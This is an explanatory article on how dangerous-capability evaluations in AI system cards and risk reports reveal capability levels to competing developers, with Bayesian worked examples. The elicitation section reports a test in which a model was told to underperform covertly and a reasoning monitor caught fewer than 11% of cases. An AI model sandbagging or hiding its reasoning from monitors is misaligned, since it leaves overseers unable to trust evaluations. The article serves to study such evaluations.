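# How published dangerous-capability evaluation results reveal capability levels to rival AI developers

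## Dangerous-capability evaluations and where their results are published

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer systems or automating AI research. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. The companies publish many of the results, usually in a long document released with the model, so that outsiders can judge the risk. Competing AI companies can read the same document and learn how capable the model is.

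*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint that stands between some actor and some harmful outcome. A skill can be impressive without meeting this definition. For example, a model that can explain uranium enrichment does not supply centrifuges, so a novice gains little from it, though a state with a civilian nuclear industry may gain more. Evaluators therefore look for the step at which a particular kind of actor would otherwise fail, and try to measure whether the model removes that obstacle.

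### What the tests look like

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, released with the Astra model on 3 September 2026, reports tests in cybersecurity, biology and AI research.

The cybersecurity example is Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 break-in challenges. OpenAI gives the model the source code of a piece of software and an isolated environment in which that software protects a secret string, called a flag. Recovering the flag proves that the model found and exploited a flaw in the software. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, meaning they had not been publicly known, and OpenAI is withholding the names of the affected software until the disclosure process is complete. Astra succeeded on 10 of the 22 targets, up from one for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

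OpenAI's working hypothesis is that a novice trying to make a known pathogen will be held back mostly by a lack of hands-on laboratory skills, which people learn at the bench and rarely write down. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates transcribed 52 procedures they had used themselves and wrote three questions about each. In every question, someone has made a mistake that caused the experiment to fail, and the model must identify and correct it. Twelve experts took the test for comparison. OpenAI set its reference line at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.44%.

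To test AI research ability, OpenAI collected 41 real bugs from its internal research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix, and asked Astra to find and resolve them. OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of wider research ability because it requires a lot of searching and no new infrastructure. Astra scored 78.05%, clearly better than its predecessor but below the level that OpenAI associates with a high capability to speed up AI development.

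### Elicitation, and results with and without safeguards

A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance through better instructions, more tools, more time, repeated attempts and sometimes extra training. In one exercise, OpenAI's security experts set Astra to work on a widely used web browser at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 subagents (further instances of the model working on parts of the problem), but no expert hints. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack, so a test stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked on a build that turned out to lack some of the browser's usual protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

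OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because somebody with better prompts or a longer run might get more out of the same model. A model might also deliberately underperform. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, compared with nearly all of them for Astra's predecessor. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not detect covert underperformance reliably. Although "lower bound" is a reasonable description of the results as a whole, some individual scores may overstate the model's capability. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test built on known browser flaws, but OpenAI suspects that the score is inflated because the model had probably encountered some of those flaws in training. In one task,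 it failed with the flaw it had been given and then succeeded by recalling a different one.

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters as a further safeguard. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) calls a model without any of these safeguards, which refuses nothing, "pre-mitigation" and a model with them "post-mitigation". Testing a pre-mitigation model gives an estimate of what an attacker could do after getting round the safeguards through trickery, retraining the model or stealing it. Testing a post-mitigation model helps show whether the safeguards work.

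Bowen and colleagues argue that either result can mislead without the other. A model that refuses every dangerous request may look safe, but if it has dangerous capabilities, its developer should give outsiders only supervised access to it, not the model itself. A model that tries to comply with dangerous requests but lacks the ability may be safe to release, but its compliance is still a warning that the developer's safeguards will not hold for a stronger successor.

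Developers measure pre-mitigation capability in different ways. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos, which has looser ones and is for vetted users. In its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 of both, Anthropic states which one it tested, and it uses Mythos where the underlying ability matters. The November versions keep this arrangement, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both Anthropic and OpenAI also make "helpful-only" versions without the safeguards. For some tests, though, OpenAI uses the ordinary model and counts every refusal as a right answer. On a 60-question test of tacit biological knowledge, this raised Astra's score from 63.33% to 90%, above the expert reference line of 80%. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tested Astra for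 OpenAI, excludes refused questions instead. A percentage in one of these documents is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

### The documents

Most results appear in a system card (some companies say "model card"), the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models runs to more than 200 pages. It covers dangerous capabilities, resistance to misuse and the model's own behaviour, and includes some forty pages of ordinary performance tests in areas such as coding, mathematics and professional work. In OpenAI's card for Astra, most of the dangerous-capability tests come with a description of the set-up, a score and the predecessor's score, and many come with a reference line. Cards have no standard length. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a review of a 2025 release, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted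 Anthropic's 150 pages with Google's brief overview for Gemini 3 Pro, and complained that both companies mentioned tests whose results they did not publish.

A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer assesses the risk from all its models as of a given date, including unreleased ones, whereas a system card covers a single product. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, makes numbered claims, for instance that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and gives the evidence for each along with a list of limitations. It identifies one of the models it covers only as "Model 2".

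Outside evaluators are the other main source. Developers often publish these evaluators' findings as a few paragraphs in their own cards. OpenAI's card includes such summaries from SecureBio on biology and from the security company Irregular on cyberattacks. Some evaluators also publish separately. METR, a research organisation that has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on risk assessments, tests models that anyone can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of this kind from November. METR also examines unpublished material. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and a good deal of other internal data.

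### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Test results matter to developers partly because developers have promised to act on them. They make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model, closer monitoring or restricted access.

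The two companies set similar thresholds for biology. OpenAI's "High" threshold applies to a model that could meaningfully help novices create known threats, and its "Critical" threshold to one that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. Anthropic's CB-1 applies to a model that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known weapon, and its CB-2 to one that could replace the rare expert talent that novel weapons require. In their autumn cards, both companies placed their newest models at the lower of their two levels.

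These thresholds are written descriptions, which no test measures directly. Developers therefore compare test results with numerical reference lines, which OpenAI calls indicative thresholds, and then apply judgement. Some of the lines come from human experts' scores, while others have a less firm basis. For three new tests of advanced biological design, OpenAI chose the lines after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and wrote of each that setting the line was difficult. No single number decides the level. Astra beat the reference line on three of the four tests for the High level in biology, two of which OpenAI thinks may have become too easy to be informative, and the company assigned the High level as a precaution.

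How much room this leaves is disputed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts Anthropic's decision that its November model stays below CB-2, but calls such decisions a function of "vibes" and asks what higher number would have changed the answer. METR's review of the August risk report partly supports this complaint. Working from much the same evidence as Anthropic, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but did not fully agree on whether they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, which METR thought plausible.

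### Who reads the results, and what they learn

Developers most readily name the public as their audience. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still unreleased. It explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it wanted to be transparent with the public and with people who work in safety and security. Many members of the public get the results second-hand. METR's estimate that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year earlier reached general readers on the day of publication through Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

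Governments read the documents to check whether a company is keeping its commitments and, in some places, its legal duties. Customers want to know what the model can do and what it will refuse to do, and investors can use the published figures to guess whose model is ahead. Rivals openly read them too. Anthropic says in its September card that its figures for other developers' models come mostly from those developers' published results and from public leaderboards.

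Published evaluation results inform rival developers as well as the public. If OpenAI writes that its model broke into a hardened browser without human guidance, a hospital's security team has a reason to patch its machines sooner, a regulator has a reason to ask about safeguards, and a competing laboratory learns what is possible. Mowshowitz observed in the 2025 review that tests of dangerous capability are often credible indications of general capability, which makes them interesting to competitors. Developers worry about this. Before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

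A disclosure can show a rival that a capability exists, how strong it is, how fast it is growing, or how the developer obtained it. A single document may reveal only one of these.

Readers learned from OpenAI's August warning that an unreleased model might be able to attack well-defended systems, but they learned little about how well. The browser attack reported in the September system card settled whether a model could do this. Until then, an outsider could doubt that any OpenAI model could carry out such an attack unaided.

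Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on Irregular's test of attacks against real software and hardware. The same summary also reports that the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. These failures are as useful as the successes to a competitor comparing its own model with Astra.

Measuring growth in a capability takes two results, and system cards usually supply both because they compare the new model with an older one. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 34 of Irregular's 226 challenges. Anthropic's November card, as Mowshowitz quotes it, has a similar comparison for biology. Graders estimated that the work expert teams had done with Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. At predicting which variants of a virus shell will assemble properly, Astra scored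 0.528 and its predecessor 0.529, so a reader of the card knows that OpenAI made no progress on that task between the two models. METR's estimate for Anthropic is a different kind of growth figure because it concerns the pace of the whole company's research.

The cards contain much less about how the developer obtained a capability. On training, OpenAI mentions diverse and filtered data and reinforcement learning (training by reward), and Anthropic mentions a proprietary mix of public, private and synthetic data, all of which a competent rival would have assumed. Both companies disclose more about their testing methods, including the number of subagents, the tools, the hours and the number of attempts. These details describe how to get a finished model to perform well, not how to build one. A rival could try OpenAI's browser set-up on its own model at once, but whether it got the same result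 would depend on the model.

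## What a rival can learn from a published safety report

A rival company's staff already have some idea of what a leading developer's models can do before they read its system card, because they have used the models on sale and know how their own work is going. How much a published result changes their estimate depends on how sure they were beforehand and how strong the evidence is. A result is strong evidence of a capability if the developer would probably have published it if its model had that capability, and probably would not have otherwise.

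Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Take an invented case. A rival's analysts think there is a probability of 0.4 that the leading developer has an unreleased model that can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The developer then publishes a risk report with a sentence describing such a break-in. The analysts estimate that a developer with this capability would publish a sentence like that with probability 0.8, since it might prefer to keep quiet. A developer without the capability would publish it with probability 0.1, perhaps because its testers had misread a fluke. The analysts' new probability is

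(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.32 / 0.38 ≈ 0.84

The analysts' estimate rose this much because a developer with the capability was eight times as likely to publish the sentence as one without it. Vaguer wording, which a developer without the capability might publish with probability 0.6, would have raised the estimate only from 0.4 to 0.47. If the developer had left the sentence out, the estimate would have fallen to 0.13, because on the same figures a developer omits it with probability 0.2 if it has the capability and 0.9 if it does not. Once rivals expect a company to report something, they can therefore learn from its omission.

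Real capabilities come in degrees, so the analysts would assign a probability to each of many skill levels, using the same calculation for each.

### Anthropic's Model 2

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering its models as of 15 July. A rival could already know a good deal about Mythos 5, then Anthropic's strongest released model, and could assume that the company had something newer in house. From the report, the rival learned that this newer model existed under the name Model 2, that it was somewhat more capable overall than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic's staff used it heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, the company said that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but does not intend to release.

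One of Anthropic's two measurements of the difference came from CoBench, a private test made from 449 real problems in the company's own research and development. According to *刚刚，Anthropic报告泄露Model 2，比Mythos 5更强的内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese AI news site Jiqizhixin (机器之心), testers give the model only the code, logs, internal messages and documents that existed at some past moment, and ask it to find the root cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic estimated that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%.

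The other measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. That was a smaller gain than Mythos 5 had made over Mythos Preview.

Mythos 5 is ahead of Mythos Preview on the index but behind it on CoBench. Chance may explain some of this. If the 449 problems count as independent trials, the difference between two models' scores has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. The 4.5-point drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 could easily be luck, while Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 almost certainly is not. A careful rival would conclude that Model 2 was much better at diagnosing research problems and perhaps only slightly better in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reached a similar view. He converted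 the 1.5 points into about a month of progress, but suspected this estimate was too low because Anthropic had built the model for internal work and had not given it a full range of general skills.

The report contains little about how Anthropic made Model 2. Jiqizhixin noted that Anthropic had left out the model's size, training cost, context length and architecture, and had not said whether it shared weights with Mythos 5. Anthropic gave more detail about training when it described safety failures. One dataset was supposed to teach an early version of Mythos 5 to admit bad behaviour. Because of a mistake in preparing the data, the model also learned the bad behaviour, and engineers had to return to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it. A rival that read this could avoid the same mistake and the retraining. That would make its model safer but hardly more capable.

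### How the Chinese press read the figures

Readers in China had the main figures within hours. Jiqizhixin posted its summary at 6.42 a.m. Beijing time on 15 August, still the evening of the 14th in the United States. Its headline called the disclosure a leak. Xinzhiyuan (新智元) followed forty minutes later with *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), which called Model 2 Anthropic's hidden "nuclear weapon". Before noon, the financial news outlet Yicai published an analysis by Lü (吕, 2026), *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*.

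All three picked out the CoBench score and the index, but they disagreed on what the numbers meant. Xinzhiyuan reported 85% as the success rate of Anthropic's human researchers on CoBench, while Jiqizhixin and Yicai reported it as Anthropic's estimate of the score needed to fully replace its staff. Anyone who read only Xinzhiyuan would have believed that Anthropic had tested its own researchers and found Model 2 about 22 points behind them. A competing laboratory would presumably read the original, which Jiqizhixin linked to.

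Lü read the report as a message to investors, in which Anthropic used the risks of its models as evidence of their performance to show that it was still at the frontier. Investors expected Anthropic to go public in October at a valuation of around two trillion dollars, and they had been asking about competition from Chinese open models. On the day the report came out, the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which Lü described as close to Claude Fable 5 in coding and agent work.

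If this is right, a rival should discount what it reads. In the invented example, a developer that gains from looking powerful might publish the sentence about a break-in with probability 0.3 even without the capability. The analysts' final estimate would then be 0.64 instead of 0.84. But parts of the report are hard to explain as advertising. An uncertain gain of 1.5 points is unimpressive, and Anthropic admitted that for almost a year it had not run its blocking biological safeguards on the traffic of some 50,000 outside contractors. Mowshowitz thought the company had volunteered a lot of alarming information, and his opinion of it improved somewhat, assuming it had not left out the worst. Anthropic may have wanted to impress investors and still have reported the figures accurately, in which case a rival loses little by taking them at face value.

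### Why a series reveals more than a single result

A single score on a private test is hard for outsiders to interpret because they cannot run the test themselves. Several scores on the same test are more useful because the test's peculiarities affect all of them and mostly cancel out when outsiders compare the scores.

OpenAI published a series of this kind on 22 November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026). The post disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better.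 According to a summary of the post, overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits for such figures, and accepted that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

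Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the 13-model record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A single figure could not have shown this change. OpenAI took the test text from its own code, so a rival can do little with the number 0.76, but it can use the news that OpenAI's pretraining suddenly began to improve much faster.

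Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noticed in the same graph that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being nearly three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years must therefore have come almost entirely from later stages of training. Pretraining improved again from GPT-5.3 onwards. The machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the graph as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining still improves models. This helps a rival decide how to divide its computing power between pretraining and later stages.

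On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) reconstructed a history of OpenAI's training in *gw's Shortform*. The break in the graph coincides with a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Version 6.2 followed five or six months later, enough time for a very large training run. On this account, OpenAI solved a problem that had held up its pretraining, applied two years of accumulated research and used previously untapped computing power. If so, the steep line might reflect a period of catching up, and a rival would be wrong to expect the same pace next year. gw noted that most of these facts were already public or commonly understood, so a well-informed competitor may have learned less from the record than the public did.

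Readers can also use a trend to convert a gap between two models into time. Another LessWrong user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used a graph in METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic that shows the company's index scores rising by 29 points a year. At that rate, Model 2's lead of 1.5 points equals about 19 days of progress. The risk report came out 30 days after the date it covers, so if the trend held over the summer, Anthropic had already advanced by more than that lead when the report was published. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 had the same date as a public model, and inferred that the two were versions of one pretrained model. This was one of the details that Jiqizhixin had looked for in the August report and not found.

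Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), so these reports will also form a series. One developer's series can prompt another developer to publish its own. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in response to OpenAI's, and wrote that laboratories rarely share such data.

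### Reading the report and testing the model

Once a model is on sale, a rival can buy access and test it. For many purposes this is better than reading a report, because the rival chooses the tasks, uses its own tools and instructions, and runs its own model under identical conditions. A report adds little to what the rival has already learned from such tests. If the analysts in the invented example had reached a probability of 0.9 through their own testing, the sentence about a break-in would have raised it by 0.09, to 0.99, instead of by 0.44.

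Outsiders have learned a lot this way. Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index, found that progress accelerated around the time developers introduced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread of short posts begun in 2024, shows that Anthropic's more recent acceleration is also visible in the public index. The slope for Anthropic's models roughly doubled in late 2025, much as OpenAI's had in 2024. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from training reasoning models at scale, and that Anthropic got it later. A rival could have worked all this out from released models.

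It could not have done so for Model 2, because that model was not for sale. For a model that is never released, the developer's report may be the only public evidence that the model exists.

Pre-mitigation results are also hard to reproduce. A customer with access to Claude Fable but not Mythos would have to bypass the safeguards to measure the underlying ability in biology or cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic publishes its own measurements. A rival gains less from a report on an open-weight model, because it can download the model and retrain it until it stops refusing.

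The same contrast between open and closed models applies to pretraining loss. In September the AI start-up Magic announced in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it had matched the raw pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the computation. It said it had then outperformed every open base model on this kind of measure. Magic could make the comparison because DeepSeek lets people download the raw model. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to finished models, so their competitors could only guess at the loss until the companies published it.

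Because CoBench is a private benchmark, rivals cannot run their own models on Anthropic's 449 problems to see how those models would score. But any laboratory that has kept its old code, logs and messages could build a similar test from the published description.

The pace of a company's research is the hardest thing to learn from its products, so even a brief disclosure about it can be informative. Anthropic reported in August that Claude now wrote the great majority of the code merged into its production systems, and that AI had sped up its research and development considerably, though by less than a factor of two. In a July post listed in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa of METR started from a single published figure, that Anthropic's contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have made individual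 researchers more than twice as productive.

Such estimates are uncertain because, as METR (2026) cautioned later that month, the amount of code people produce is difficult to translate into research productivity. METR also cited a survey in which Anthropic's researchers put their speed-up from Mythos Preview at around fourfold. According to Jiqizhixin, Anthropic explained that people give the model the tasks that suit it best, and that finishing individual tasks faster does not speed up the whole process by the same amount. Much of the evidence also stays private. Anthropic supplied an internal review, some results of its monitoring for acceleration and details of its staff survey for METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerned the February risk report. It had published none of this material, so rivals saw its conclusion but only part of the evidence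 behind it.

### Noise in the published figures

A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try very hard. Suppose that the developer in the invented example reports that its model failed to break into a well-defended system, and that a developer without the capability would report this with probability 0.9. If thorough testers miss a real capability one time in ten, the reported failure lowers the rival analysts' probability that the developer has the capability from 0.4 to 0.07. If hasty testers miss it half the time, the probability falls only to 0.27. The hours, tools and number of attempts listed in a system card therefore matter to a rival almost as much as the score. Anthropic had not put Model 2 through the full set of tests it runs before an outside release, and admitted that it was less sure of this model's abilities than of its public models'.

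A rival that takes high scores at face value can also overestimate how useful a model is in practice. METR found in another note that software project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test.

Some tests have become so easy that strong and very strong models both score near the maximum. A rival who sees such a score can't tell whether the model has improved slightly or greatly. Anthropic conceded in its August report that its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability, and that it was less confident in its assessment of automated research as a result. From these tests, Anthropic could judge little better than its competitors how far its newest models had advanced.

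Comparing developers raises further difficulties. For example, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explained that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the average loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their published losses per token will be 0.90 and 0.69. OpenAI's staff replied that it was not hard to adjust for this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

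Deliberate distortion would be harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. Its loss would be infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. They expect auditors to catch anything so crude but worry about subtler versions.

Even OpenAI's series may not be entirely consistent. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not account for how OpenAI's models changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the way they split text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI describes the set of test text as small.

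The loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had capability scores of 127 and 149 despite roughly the same loss, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A competitor that knew only the losses would have judged the two models equally capable.

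In 2026 the measures diverged in the opposite direction. OpenAI's loss record breaks sharply from its earlier trend, while two indices of overall capability do not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR suggested on 5 December that the gap may arise because models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens. A rival that tracked the loss but not the indices might think that OpenAI's progress had become seven times as fast.

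## Announcements that a model has crossed a capability threshold

A developer announcing that a model has reached a capability threshold usually publishes the threshold's name and written definition, along with the safeguards that now apply. The test scores may come at the same time or weeks later in the system card. From the announcement alone, a competitor learns only that the developer has classified the model as above the threshold. How much this reveals depends on how the developer decides, and in most of the early announcements the developer said it was unsure whether the model had reached the threshold.

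### Anthropic's ASL-3 activation

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards stricter than any it had used before. Anthropic said it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required them if a model had reached the capability threshold, or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic had established that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing the new protections anyway because it expected a later model to need them.

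The ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 included classifiers, smaller AI systems that read users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. One control limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out files as large as the weights. Anthropic said it might remove these protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

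A rival could conclude from this that Anthropic's tests no longer clearly ruled out that Opus 4 could help someone build a weapon, but not that the model was able to do so.

### How the decision rule affects the signal

Suppose that a rival's analysts put the probability that a developer's new model has some dangerous capability at 0.30. The developer follows a precautionary rule and announces a crossing whenever it cannot rule the capability out. It would make the announcement in 95% of cases where the model has the capability, and in 50% of cases where it does not, because the tests often leave room for doubt. After an announcement, the analysts' probability is

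(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.50) = 0.285 / 0.635 ≈ 0.45

Now suppose that the developer follows a strict rule and announces a crossing only when it has firm evidence. It would announce in 90% of cases where the model has the capability and in 5% where it does not. The analysts' probability becomes

(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 ≈ 0.89

Under the precautionary rule, a developer with the capability is 1.9 times as likely to make the announcement as one without it, compared with 18 times as likely under the strict rule. Almost all of this difference comes from false alarms.

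If the developer tests the model and announces nothing, the analysts lower their probability to about 0.04 under either rule. A developer that announces at the first doubt therefore reveals much more by staying silent than by announcing.

### Early designations by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its upcoming models to reach the High level in biology. The following month it treated ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as the first model at that level. OpenAI wrote that it did so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model could give novices the help that defines this level.

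Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* provides for early-warning evaluations, each with an "alert threshold" meant to be reached before what the company calls a critical capability level. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, reported that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. The company said it needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the critical level, and it added safeguards in the meantime.

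Deep Think had also reached the alert threshold for helping cyberattackers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had before it. Google DeepMind published detailed cybersecurity scores. On one set of hacking challenges, the model solved 73 of 76 easy ones, all 13 medium ones and 3 of 13 hard ones, so a competitor could see roughly how difficult a challenge it could solve. For its tests on CBRN weapons, the company withheld details of the attack scenarios to prevent misuse.

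Successive models can have the same alert status even as their capabilities grow. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms and policies, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger cyber capabilities than its predecessor but still reached only the alert threshold, not the critical level.

OpenAI also gave advance warning about cybersecurity, saying in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level. It defined this level as the ability either to develop working zero-day attacks against well-defended systems or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that the warning included two scores on a hacking exercise, 27% for GPT-5 in August and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in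 November. A rival could learn more from these scores than from the High label.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the company's next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as very capable in cybersecurity but short of the High threshold. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first High model in this area, though its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that it again lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity". A competitor that relied on the post would have assumed something like the strict rule in the example, but the system card describes the precautionary one.

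In the same card, OpenAI treated the model as High in biology "like other recent models". Once a developer gives every new model the same designation, rivals learn nothing more from it, because a new model would get the designation with or without the capability.

### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In July 2026, OpenAI said it placed GPT-5.6 below Critical because the models found vulnerabilities and pieces of attacks but could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by themselves.

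On 7 August, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, based on tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the model met the threshold, citing evidence gathered since the warning. Because OpenAI doubted Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, it had built a private version of the test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in one of its attacks. OpenAI also cited a successful attack on a hardened browser and another that took full control of a hardened operating system.

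The two announcements roughly match the two rules in the example. An analyst who started at 0.30 would have moved to 0.45 in August and to about 0.94 in September, if the second judgement rested on new evidence. The August announcement was weaker evidence, but rivals had it 27 days before the release on 3 September, when they could start testing Astra themselves.

In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). It also rated Astra, but not Sol, High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI had therefore released a model rated High or above in all three areas that its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting the self-improvement result. OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was deploying externally,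 which leaves open whether an internal model had reached the level earlier.

Anthropic now treats even its less powerful recent models as CB-1, its level for help with known weapons, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same weapons-related protections as the larger Claude Opus 5. It has also become less sure that its strongest models fall short of CB-2, the level for novel weapons, and called its decision to keep Mythos 5 below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

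### What a developer gains and pays

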